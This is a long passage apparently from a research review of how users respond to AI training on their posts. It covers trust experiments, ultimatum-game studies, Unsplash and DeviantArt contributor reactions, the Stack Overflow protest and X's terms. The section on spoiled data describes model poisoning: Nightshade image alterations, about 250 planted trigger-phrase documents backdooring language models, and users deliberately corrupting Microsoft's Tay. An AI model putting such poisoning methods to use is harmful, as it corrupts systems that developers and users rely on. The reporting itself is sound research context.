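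The researchers also tried to measure behaviour by placing Google advertisements for a fictional financial adviser. People clicked on 0.88% of the advertisements that invited them to share financial information with an AI, compared with 1.97% of those that mentioned a human. The relative difference is large, but it comes from only 31 clicks, and people may ignore an advertisement for many reasons other than distrust.

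Lefkeli and colleagues suggest that people expect an AI to pass their information to a larger audience, which makes them feel exploited. In the experiment with the new brand, dealing with an AI raised the expected audience by 0.58 points. Each additional point of expected audience was associated with a 0.72-point increase in feeling exploited, and each additional point of feeling exploited with a 0.38-point decrease in trust. Multiplying the three numbers gives a fall in trust of about 0.16 points, so this mechanism would account for only roughly a third of the total fall of 0.50. People answered the trust questions first, so some may have answered the questions about audience and exploitation to match the distrust they had already expressed.

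A promise of confidentiality roughly halved the gap in trust between a company with an AI financial adviser and one with a human adviser. The researchers asked 484 people to imagine discussing their savings with an adviser, and told half of them that the company would encrypt the call and not share the details with third parties. This raised trust in the company with the AI from 3.96 to 4.66, and in the company with the human from 4.85 to 5.09.

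Users who read a typical training notice, by contrast, learn that their posts will go to more places than they had thought. If Lefkeli and colleagues are right about expected audiences, such a notice should reduce trust unless it also contains a believable limit, such as a promise to exclude private messages. The content of a notice probably matters more than whether the company sends one, which may be why information seems to raise trust in some experiments and not in others.

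Companies can also raise trust without protecting users' data any better. In another of the nine experiments, participants read about a dating app that would match people using either a human expert or an algorithm. Among those the researchers had not first reminded of being exploited, average trust was 3.27 when the app's picture showed a plain AI, 4.48 when it showed a human-like one and 4.39 when it showed a human. The human-like AI picture raised trust by 1.2 points over the plain one, far more than the confidentiality promise did in the other experiment, although the app would have handled the data in the same way.

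### Known and unknown risks

Vague information about a risk can also put people off. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* with 610 people in a simulated online shop. Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar), or submit personal data to an AI and get a personalised basket worth 35. If they chose the personalised basket, their data might leak to a seller, who would then charge them 30 coins more.

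Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%. For them, the personalised basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, six more than the standard one. Others knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Even at 50%, the personalised basket was worth 20 coins on average, the same as the standard one. In comparison groups, a lottery with the same odds decided who paid the extra 30 coins, and there was no leak.

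When people knew the odds, about half chose the AI, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When they knew only the range of the odds, 56% chose it if they faced a lottery. The share was 42% if a leak could reveal preferences such as their attitude to risk, and 34% if it could reveal their age, gender and income. Uncertainty about the odds therefore deterred people when their privacy was at stake, but not when only money was.

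Most notices about AI training leave users with this kind of uncertainty. A company that says it "may" use posts to improve its products doesn't tell users how likely a model is to reproduce their posts. On this evidence, a notice that gave a credible estimate might deter fewer people than a vague one, especially since the risk is very low for a post that appears only once. But Erlei and colleagues studied leaks that cost people money, and someone who objects to training on principle may not care how small the risk is.

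Participants were also willing to pay for certainty. They could bid for protection in a second round. In the leak groups, this protection was a label that identified safe AI systems. No one could gain more than 15 coins from the protection, but people who had chosen the AI in the first round bid an average of 17.7. Those who obtained the protection had nearly four times the odds of choosing the AI in the second round, partly because people who liked the AI had bid more.

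The label in this experiment was always accurate, but Erlei and colleagues point out that real privacy labels, such as Apple's, don't always match what companies do. An opt-out from AI training would probably reassure more people if an independent auditor confirmed that the company respected it.

### How far the experiments apply to a training notice

None of these experiments tested how people react when a social network they use announces that it will train AI on their posts. The Clemson researchers mentioned AI training, but asked about hypothetical studies and future conversations. Ofcom used a social platform, but tested the sharing of age, gender and region. The sleep-app and shopping experiments did not involve posts or a social network. Other researchers have told people that their choices in a bargaining game would train an AI, but they studied behaviour rather than trust.

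Unlike most participants in these experiments, a user who receives a real notice may have years of posts on the platform, friends she would lose by leaving and a firm opinion of the company. She also learns of a change to terms she had already accepted, while participants usually saw the terms before they shared anything. Someone who would have accepted AI training when she joined may still resent hearing about it ten years later.

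A social network could directly test whether notices and choices raise trust by sending different notices to randomly chosen groups of users, offering some of them an easier opt-out, and comparing trust and posting over several months. Outside researchers can't easily run this experiment because they don't control the notices.

Research on labelling AI-made work examines the disclosure of AI use, so it is not evidence about training notices. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke at the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed the use of AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as a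 statement that a human had reviewed the AI's output, did not prevent the fall. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, tested how much detail about AI use news readers should get.

These disclosures describe how somebody produced a piece of work. Students may trust a professor less for grading with AI because they think she has taken a shortcut. A training notice describes what a company will do with people's own work, which raises questions about permission and payment instead. The 16% fall in trust therefore can't be used to estimate how much trust a platform loses by announcing AI training.

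Reimann and Schilke found that trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the use of AI, which may still be relevant to platforms. If the same is true of AI training, LinkedIn would have lost more trust among the Americans who learned about its training from the news than among the Europeans it emailed in advance.

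## How people behave once told they are training an AI

Users who distrust a platform may carry on posting as before, and even those who trust it completely may post differently once they know that a model will learn from them. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis used a bargaining game, in which people's choices cost them real money, to study how this knowledge changes behaviour.

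### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder, such as keeping $8 of $10 and offering $2. The players get those amounts only if the responder accepts. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

A responder who cared only about money would take the $2, but many people turn down offers this low. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection as costly punishment, since the responder gives up $2 to deprive an unfair proposer of $8. Rejecting an offer from a stranger she will never meet again gives her only the satisfaction of refusing, but when the proposer learns from her answers, rejection also signals that low offers will fail. This makes the game suitable for studying AI training.

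*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) sets out the basic design. In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI as proposer and half with another person. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" during the game. They told the other 103 nothing about training.

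Rejecting offers cost players very little. Their bonus was 5% of what they won in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost at most 10 cents. If all six amounts came up equally often, a player who rejected every unfair offer lost about 5 cents on average over the whole session.

### Training an AI to be fair

The players who were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the others, while the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. The reported test statistic implies a modest gap of roughly 0.36 standard deviations. If you picked one player at random from each group, the one training the AI would be stricter about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the training made no difference.

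These players had a selfish reason to reject unfair offers, because they expected to bargain with the same AI later. The second experiment added a group who knew that only other people would bargain with it. This group rejected unfair offers as often as players training the AI for themselves, and both groups differed from the uninformed players by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reported similar results when players believed that nobody in the study would encounter the AI.

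Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same main result. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When the researchers invited people back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI the first time were still stricter. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, they returned after two or three days, and the initial experiment had taken only about five minutes.

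The researchers call this a habit, but that is a strong word for behaviour people picked up in five minutes. A returning player may have remembered what she did last time and wanted to be consistent, or she may not have believed the assurance. But brief experience can change how people play this game. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to decide on behalf of a "teacher" who objected to unequal splits even when they were in his favour. Afterwards, participants rejected more such splits when their own money was at stake.

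### Why players gave up money

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* gives the best evidence against a purely selfish explanation. In the paper's three experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that the AI would learn to respond to offers, not make them. Some of those participants expected to make offers to it in a later session. If the AI learned to accept $1, they could keep $9, so accepting low offers would earn them more money now and later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers infer that people relied on intuition, although someone who cares more about fairness than about a few cents could make the same choice deliberately.

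Dislike of AI also seems unlikely to explain the 2023 results, because players treated offers from the AI and from humans alike. But only a simple icon showed who was making each offer. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that reduced payoffs in five economic games when their partner was an AI, so hostility may matter more in other settings.

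Players might also have behaved better because they felt watched. The researchers tested this by removing the webcam icon, and the effect remained. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because everyone in an experiment knows that somebody is recording their answers.

The researchers did not ask players for their reasons, so the evidence that people changed their behaviour is much better than the evidence about why. Kool doubts that players felt a strong duty to improve AI. He suggested to WashU that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

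### Who reads the notice

Players in the early experiments could hardly avoid learning about the training, whereas a social media user can dismiss the notice and keep scrolling. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) brought the game closer to that situation by testing three ways a consent process could change behaviour. People who agree to training may differ from those who refuse, knowing about the training may alone change what people do, or people may change their behaviour only if they read the details.

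In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether players could opt in to AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most players opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, but those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

The second experiment compared brief and detailed notices. People did not spend noticeably longer on the detailed ones, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount with both. Perhaps people decide how much time to give a notice before they see how long it is. That would fit Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's finding that people barely glance at long terms of service.

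The 2026 results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, in which players changed their behaviour without choosing to read anything. The most likely reason is that the earlier players got the essential facts in their instructions, including who would face the AI, and then saw reminders as they played, whereas few platforms remind users when they post.

People who chose to read the notice may also have already differed from those who did not. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (2015) mentions earlier research in which people with a greater self-rated "need for cognition", roughly the enjoyment of thinking hard, rejected more unfair offers. Such people might well read more notices. But the paper itself found that more reflective people accepted more unfair offers, so it is hard to say how a difference in temperament would affect the results.

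Non-readers and uninformed players behaved similarly, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that readers would have rejected more unfair offers anyway. If a fifth of people are natural readers, and they reject 15 percentage points more unfair offers than everyone else whatever they have read, the uninformed group would contain the same fifth. Its average would then be only 3 points above the non-readers' average. An experiment would need thousands of players to detect such a small gap reliably.

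In the 2023 experiments, researchers decided at random who was told about the training, so the results show that information by itself can change behaviour, at least when people can't miss it. It is still uncertain how much of the later gap came from reading and how much from differences between people who read and people who don't.

### What this means for notices and consent

If these results carry over to platforms, a company can announce AI training without much effect on what its users do, because most won't read the announcement. The company would meet its duty to inform people and keep collecting the same data. To find out whether users are informed, a regulator should therefore measure how many opened and understood the notice, rather than how many emails the company sent. A rule requiring longer notices might have no effect.

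Opt-in rules don't fully solve this problem, because people will agree to training without finding out what it involves, as the 2026 players did. The players were volunteers in a paid study and may have assumed that agreeing was part of the job. Users who want to get past a pop-up have a similar reason to press "yes".

People's privacy choices also depend on whether they start out with privacy. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then let them swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, but only 9.7% of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. Similarly, a user who believes that a platform already has her photos may agree to AI training that she would have refused when she joined.

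Developers have a problem too, because people who read the notice supply different data from people who don't. Suppose that readers reject 60% of unfair offers, non-readers reject 40%, and a fifth of people read the notice. An AI trained on all of them would learn a rejection rate of 44%, which describes neither group. If the developer later writes a clearer notice and more people read it, that rate will rise even though nobody's preferences have changed. Treiman and colleagues recommend documenting these shifts, which would require a company to record who read which notice.

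### From a bargaining game to a social network

The effect is likely to be weaker on a social network. A player in the game knows what the AI will learn from a rejection, but the heron photographer doesn't know what a model will learn from her caption, and one caption has almost no effect on it anyway. She is also writing for her friends, who would have to read a worse caption if she wrote one to make a point to Meta.

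The players made every choice within minutes of hearing about the training, but a user may read one email about it in April and post in October. A notice sent in 2025 can't have influenced what someone posted in 2012, though they can still delete those posts.

However, the game may understate how strongly users react. Players had no grievance against the researchers and little to lose, whereas an illustrator may believe the model threatens her income. She also has options the players lacked, such as leaving the platform. The experiments measured how people act when they want to teach an AI something, but many users would rather not help train one at all.

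The closest everyday parallel is probably the recommendation feed. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, in an article republished by GovTech, that she swipes past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. This works because the feed responds quickly and she can see the result. X collects engagement as well as posts to train Grok, so habits like this can end up in a language model's training data even if the user wasn't thinking about Grok.

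### Spoiled data and self-censorship

People have also tried to teach an AI bad behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recall that users intentionally trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours. Like a recommendation feed, Tay reacted quickly and in public, so users could see that they were succeeding, but someone who fills her captions with nonsense to spoil a model will not see any result for months, if ever.

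Artists can use a more precise tool called Nightshade, which Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name. It alters a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. If enough people treated their heron photos with it, a model trained on them might draw something else when asked for a heron. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt an image model's response to a particular prompt. Other researchers have since developed LightShed, which detects and removes such alterations, so the protection may not last.

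Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that only about 250 planted documents could make language models of various sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The models behaved normally without the phrase. Users who write careless posts in protest aren't planting triggers, so a small group with technical skill could do more damage than a large number of them.

Withholding data takes less skill. Vincent, in *a short guide to data strikes*, advises people to opt out of training by default and to opt in only if they benefit directly or the company gives more in return. In a data strike, as in a labour strike, people collectively withhold something a company needs. The guide doesn't measure how many people follow its advice. Some people contribute less, as Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) found among photographers on the image site Unsplash in *AI and the Dynamic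 Supply of Training Data*.

Self-censorship is harder to observe, because researchers usually can't see what people decide not to post. For *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer used the company's data to follow 3.9 million users for 17 days. They found that 71% typed at least one post or comment that they then didn't publish. They knew when someone had typed and abandoned text, but did not read it. The study predates generative AI, and some of those people were probably just correcting themselves, but it shows that holding back is common on a social network and that counting published posts misses it.

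Fear of being watched can also change what people read. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Those readers had reason to fear that the government would take a personal interest in them, and AI training does not usually involve that kind of interest. The parallel is closer for someone on a miscarriage forum who thinks a model might repeat her story or help a stranger identify her. She could keep posting about other things but leave out the details others would need to help her.

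## What contributors did when their work became training data

Players in a bargaining game risk a few cents, so their behaviour is a weak guide to what people do with work they care about. Natural experiments, which compare people affected by a real event with people who were not, can be more informative. One began in August 2020, when Unsplash, a website where photographers give their pictures away, released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that anyone could use to train commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) examines how the photographers reacted.

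### How Unsplash chose the pictures

Unsplash has about 6 million photos and illustrations from roughly 360,000 contributors. Its licence already let anyone use most of them for free, even commercially. The LITE dataset made 25,000 of the images easier to train on by supplying keywords, landmarks and colour measurements for each one, which take a lot of computation to produce. Developers could download the images separately.

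Timothy Carbone, Unsplash's head of data, selected the pictures with a short database query. It looked for pictures that tagging software had labeled as nature with more than 90% confidence, that Unsplash's editors had chosen to feature, and that were still online. The query stopped at 25,000 pictures. Carbone told the researchers that a single theme would be more useful for training AI than a mix of themes, and that featured pictures were less likely to disappear from the site.

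Photographers could not volunteer for the dataset or opt out of it. A photographer might be left out because the editors had featured her street scenes and not her woodland photos, because the software's confidence score for her misty lake was only 85%, or because the query had already returned enough pictures. These reasons have little to do with her opinion of AI or how many photos she planned to upload the next year, so the photographers outside the dataset are a reasonable comparison group. If Unsplash had asked for volunteers, people who liked AI would have come forward, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of being in the dataset from the effect of liking AI.

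Unsplash also released data on its whole collection, including the comparison group's photos, but only to vetted applicants for non-commercial research. The study therefore measures how photographers reacted to easy commercial access, compared with photographers whose work was only in the restricted release. If the restricted release also discouraged photographers, the study understates the total effect.

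### Comparing changes instead of totals

Peukert and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that before the dataset's release, photographers in both groups upload 10 photos a month. Afterwards, those with photos in the dataset upload 5 and the others upload 9. The first group's uploads fall by 5, but they would probably have fallen by 1 anyway, as the second group's did. The estimated effect is the remaining fall of 4 photos, or 40% of the original 10.

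The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before the release. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from a co-author's business school, reports that they did behave similarly then.

### What the photographers did

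The study compared 8,298 photographers in the dataset with 3,754 outside it. Among those who stayed active, photographers in the dataset cut their monthly uploads by about 40% relative to the others. The drop was larger among photographers who had professional equipment and among those who were more successful. Photographers with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as those with one.

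The effect also grew after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar image generators became widely available. In 2020 a photographer might have thought of AI training as a way to help software sort pictures. Two years later, she could see that a model trained on landscapes could produce them, and that some of her customers might settle for those instead of hers.

But money could explain part of the later fall. In October 2022 Unsplash opened a paid service, Unsplash+, whose licence forbids the use of pictures for machine learning. According to Esade, photographers in the dataset were three times more likely to join it than the others. Some may have saved their new pictures for Unsplash+ because of this licence, and some because it paid. The photographers in the dataset were also already more active, so Unsplash may have been more willing to accept them.

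Few people left altogether. A table in the 2025 revision of *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* shows that about 4.5% of photographers in the dataset lost or closed their accounts, compared with 3.8% of the others, but the paper's text reverses these figures. If the table is right, Unsplash lost about 58 of 8,298 accounts because of the dataset. Pictures in the dataset were also slightly more likely to stay online than other pictures, as Carbone had expected of featured work. The main reaction was to stop adding pictures, so counting only closed accounts would leave out most of the reaction.

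Many of the photographers also had Instagram accounts, and their posting there didn't change significantly. This helps to rule out some other explanations. If nature photographers had travelled less than others during the pandemic, for example, they would have had fewer pictures for Instagram too. They also don't seem to have moved their work from Unsplash to Instagram, since that would have increased their posts there.

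To see what kind of pictures Unsplash lost, the researchers also compared the keywords of each new upload with those of pictures already on the site a year before the release. In the 2024 version, variety across all photographers fell by about 5% and novelty by about 30%. Individual photographers' work became somewhat less varied but no less novel, so most of the change came from who was still uploading. Esade gives milder figures from the later work, in which the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5% over three years. A developer who already has thousands of pictures of beach sunsets gains little from another one, so even a small loss of variety could matter more than an equally small drop in the number of pictures.

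### Whether uploads really fell by 40%

The 40% figure is less reliable than it looks because the two groups started from very different levels. Photographers in the dataset had been uploading 3.44 pictures a month and the others 1.33. This gap is expected, since someone who uploads more has more chances of having a picture chosen. But when groups start so far apart, comparing absolute changes can show an effect where there is none.

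Suppose the dataset had no effect at all, and everyone's uploads fell by two thirds because people lost interest in the site:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 3.44 | 1.15 | −2.29 |
| Outside the dataset | 1.33 | 0.44 | −0.89 |

The difference between the changes is 1.40 pictures a month, or 41% of what the first group used to upload. The method would show a large effect even though both groups had cut back by the same proportion. A general decline of two thirds may be unlikely, but a decline of one third would still produce a false effect of about 20%.

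Peukert and colleagues' revision includes a check that compares percentage changes instead, which shows no significant effect overall. Without the most prolific 5% to 10% of photographers, whose uploads can swing the average, the estimated fall is about 16% to 18%. The photographers probably did cut back, but the evidence better supports a fall of about a sixth than one of 40%. The same problem could exaggerate the differences between professionals and amateurs, if professionals also uploaded more at the start.

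### What the photographers knew

Nobody measured how many photographers had heard about the dataset. Unsplash sent contributors a newsletter by default, and the researchers infer from this that the photographers knew, but many people delete newsletters unread.

If only half of the photographers knew and the rest carried on as before, that half would have had to cut its uploads by 80% to produce an average fall of 40%. An average fall of 17% would need a cut of 34%, which is easier to believe. The most active photographers may have been better informed, which would make the 40% fall somewhat easier to believe too.

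For the dataset's release to explain the difference between the two groups, photographers also had to know whether their own pictures were included. If they had all read that Unsplash was releasing 25,000 pictures but none had checked which ones, both groups should have reacted in the same way. So either many photographers found out that they were included, or the groups differed in some other way. Asking photographers why they cut back might have shown which explanation was right, but the researchers did not do this.

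The study can't show whether a personal notice would have helped, because Unsplash's photographers weren't split into those who got one and those who didn't. A clear notice might have made the fall bigger by reaching people who never found out, or smaller by telling others before they heard the news elsewhere.

An option to refuse AI training would more likely have kept people uploading, at least those who objected to the training but otherwise liked the site. Photographers could withdraw a picture only by deleting it, which also hid it from everyone they wanted to reach. Unsplash+ was popular among photographers in the dataset, which is consistent with demand for a less drastic option, though the service offered payment as well as protection.

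### If Unsplash had released everything

In the 2024 version of their paper, Peukert and colleagues estimate that making the whole catalogue available for commercial AI would have halved the flow of new pictures. They call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and compare the scenario to a law letting AI companies train on any copyrighted work. The 2025 revision still mentions a half in its introduction but gives 39% in the body.

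The lower figure is close to what you would get if every photographer reacted like those in the dataset. That is doubtful, because the dataset contained only pictures that editors had chosen to feature, and successful photographers reacted more strongly than others. Someone who uploads a few holiday snaps has less to lose and might not bother to stop.

Photographers may also have minded being singled out. A rule that applied to everyone might cause less resentment, or it might cause more, because it would get far more publicity and photographers could organise against it. If every website had to allow AI training, a photographer could not avoid it by leaving Unsplash for another site. She would have to accept it or stop publishing online. The study shows only what people did when they could still post on Instagram instead.

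The calculation is also only as reliable as the 40% estimate. If the true fall among photographers in the dataset was about a sixth, releasing the whole catalogue would have reduced the number of new pictures on Unsplash by about a sixth, even if everyone had reacted in the same way.

### Art sites that added or banned AI

On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt, one of the largest websites for sharing art, gave its artists two reasons to be angry when it launched DreamUp, an AI image generator, and included everyone's art in the training data by default. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 people who make jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts. Both groups' pictures were on the site, but an image generator competes much more directly with digital artists than with craftspeople.

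Digital artists who did not use AI published 21% fewer works after the launch, relative to the craft artists. That is about 0.3 fewer works a month, from an average of 1.43. The data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 6% to 34%. An analysis comparing absolute numbers found a fall of 12%, which could be due to chance. Lin may have missed some of the angriest artists, because her data do not include those who had closed their accounts before she collected them.

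Digital artists who also used Instagram did not post significantly less there, which suggests that they were reacting to DeviantArt rather than discouraged by the other image generators that had come out in the months before DreamUp. Lin also found no sign that artists were holding back their best work, or that AI pictures were drawing viewers away from them. She thinks they were worried about imitation or felt that the site had stolen from them.

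DeviantArt's experience is discouraging for companies that hope to win contributors back by changing their training policies. Artists could opt out from the start, and after two days the site began excluding their art from training by default. They still published less through the end of 2023, when Lin's study period ended. However, the site kept its generator, DreamUp, so artists who disliked the tool itself still had a reason to stay away.

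About 11% of the artists in Lin's sample used AI, and those who were already on the site published 55% to 60% more after the launch. DeviantArt could therefore appear active while receiving less art made without AI. That would be a problem for a developer who wanted to use the site's archive as a source of human work.

Artists on Lofter, a Chinese site for artists and writers, reacted to the launch of an AI tool alone. Lofter launched an image generator on 6 March 2023, said the same day that it had not trained the tool on users' work, and took it offline two days later. Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, found that artists became less active after the launch, especially popular artists and those who also posted on other sites. Lin cites an earlier version of the paper, which reported that artists published 40% to 50% fewer works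 and that the decline continued after Lofter removed the tool.

Graffiti Kingdom, another Chinese art site, banned AI-generated pictures in February 2023, and its artists became more active, though the rise was much smaller than the fall on Lofter. The rise may not have included all artists. According to Peukert and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the study, artists with copyright concerns became less active after the ban.

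Huang and colleagues argue that artists were responding to what each decision implied about the site's attitude to human creators. That would explain why removing the tool from Lofter didn't bring them back. Many artists may also have disbelieved Lofter's statement about its training data. When the researchers analysed what Lofter's users wrote, they found that the three main complaints were that AI would replace artists, that its pictures were poor, and that it infringed copyright, which is the only one of the three about training.

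The largest fall on any of these sites was at DeviantArt, whose owner denied using members' work. That fall is hard to attribute to training, because DreamUp's arrival could have driven artists away even if it had been trained on other people's pictures. Unsplash provides cleaner evidence on training because it released a dataset without launching a generator.

NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*, a summary from the researchers' university, says that what platforms tell contributors about training data, attribution and payment can influence whether they stay. The advice is sensible, but neither Lofter nor Graffiti Kingdom tried different messages on different artists, so the study can't show which promises would have kept them.

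### From a photo library to a social network

Most people on Facebook differ from these photographers and artists in why they post and what they would lose by stopping. An Unsplash contributor publishes for strangers, often to build a reputation, and can stop without losing touch with anyone, whereas the heron photographer would lose her friends' replies if she stopped posting.

*Good Question!* (2026) cites research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, which gave them another way to get answers. Programming forums on Reddit, where members have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop. These programmers were not protesting about AI training, but the contrast suggests that people are slower to abandon a site when they go there for company as well as information.

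Unsplash's contributors had also agreed to let anyone use their pictures commercially, which most people never do, and some still contributed less when the use was AI training. People who never expected a stranger to use their photos might object more strongly, even if they find it harder to leave a platform.

The Instagram results can be read as a small test of how contributors to a social network respond to AI training. Meta announced in September 2023 that it had trained AI features partly on public Instagram photos. Lin's study followed DeviantArt artists until that December and found no significant fall in their Instagram posting over the period as a whole. Some of them were withholding their pictures from one company's AI while supplying them to Meta's. They may not have heard about Meta's training, and three months is a short time to detect a change. They may also have needed Instagram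 too much to give it up, because their customers were there.

A reasonable guess is that AI training would reduce posting on a social network mainly among people who use it as a portfolio, such as illustrators and professional photographers. They are a small share of users but supply much of the carefully made work that an AI developer would most want.

### The Stack Overflow protest

The photographers on Unsplash mostly left their old pictures on the site, but in May 2024 some Stack Overflow contributors tried to withdraw their existing posts. Stack Overflow had agreed to let OpenAI use its archive, which held more than 59 million questions and answers, according to OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*. Volunteers had written them for other programmers, without pay, and OpenAI would now use them to help improve a chatbot that answered programmers' questions in the volunteers' place.

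ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* quotes one member who wrote, "I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one." Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* describes a user called Ben who tried to delete his highest-rated answers and found that the site did not let users delete popular answers. He replaced them with a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the originals and suspended his account for seven days.

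Moderators regarded the answers as part of a collective work, which users could delete only in exceptional cases, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024). This view has some merit, because programmers who find a good answer to an obscure problem have an interest in its staying online, as do the people who corrected and improved it. But that is a reason to keep the answers on the site for programmers to read, and it doesn't explain why Stack Overflow should be free to supply them to OpenAI.

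Stack Overflow had the stronger legal position. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reported that contributors had accepted terms under which their posts were "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". Ben therefore had no right to end the licence by deleting his posts, as a photographer could on Unsplash by deleting her picture. Deletion would also have come too late to affect models already trained on Stack Overflow's public pages.

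Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, told the reporters that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. That comparison is unfair because most visitors only read the site and have nothing to delete. But even if only one user in a hundred had written anything, 300 protesters would be 0.03% of the writers.

His count covers only people who did something the company could see. It leaves out anyone who read about the suspensions and decided not to risk one, and anyone who quietly stopped answering questions. Most of the Unsplash photographers also seem to have quietly stopped contributing. Even a few hundred people can matter a lot to the site if they wrote many of its best answers. Andy Rotering, a developer who had used the site daily for 15 years, told ABC News that he worried the company "could be inadvertently hurting its greatest resource".

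Stack Overflow's falling activity can't be used to measure how many people quietly stopped contributing in protest. The decline began after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, well before the OpenAI deal, and programmers had reason to ask fewer questions once a chatbot could answer them. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need a deal that covered only some contributors' answers, much as the Unsplash dataset included only some contributors' work. Stack Overflow licensed its whole archive, so there was no comparison group.

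## X's 2024 terms and the move to Bluesky

X also changed its terms for everyone at once, so, as with Stack Overflow, there is no comparison group. The terms took effect on 15 November 2024, ten days after a US presidential election in which X's owner, Elon Musk, spent heavily to help Donald Trump win. That month, millions of people joined Bluesky, a smaller network that works much like the old Twitter. Some said they left X because of AI training, but X had given its users several other reasons to leave.

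### From the Grok setting to the new terms

X switched on Grok training by default in July 2024, and users discovered the setting later that month. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the company to court in August. X then agreed not to train Grok on the posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August.

On 16 October X announced new terms that explicitly allowed AI training on users' posts and required lawsuits against X to be filed in Texas courts. According to Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Bluesky*, X made another unpopular announcement the same day, that people would be able to see posts by users who had blocked them. Morris (2024), in *Twitter/X will now allow third parties to train AI models*, noted that the new privacy policy mentioned an opt-out from training by outside companies but didn't make clear how to use it.

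Users then argued over whether the Grok opt-out setting still applied. BusinessDay reported that it was unclear whether the new terms removed that option, and noted that the terms made no exception for private accounts. Some users said they had begun deleting photos of themselves.

X still offered the setting in 2026. But the confusion was reasonable, and X could have prevented much of it by mentioning the setting in the licence.

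### Bluesky's growth week by week

Bluesky had three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). The figures for that autumn come from the same paper, Bluesky's announcements, Scire (2024) and Newsio's *Why X’s new terms of service are driving some users to leave* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Bluesky accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | 13 million | Bluesky |
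| About 7 November | About 14 million | Calculated from Scire |
| 13 November | 15 million | Scire |
| 14 November | Nearly 16 million | Scire |
| 19 November | 20 million | Bluesky |
| 21 November | 21 million | Newsio |
| December | 25.9 million | *Who Belongs Together?* |

Bluesky gained about two million accounts in the week before X's terms took effect on 15 November and about five million in the week after. But growth had sped up before the terms took effect. Bluesky passed 15 million accounts on Wednesday 13 November and was close to 16 million by Thursday afternoon, so it may already have been adding nearly a million a day. Over the next week it averaged about 700,000 a day. People had also known about the deadline for a month and could leave before it, so the timing is weak evidence of whether the terms caused the increase.

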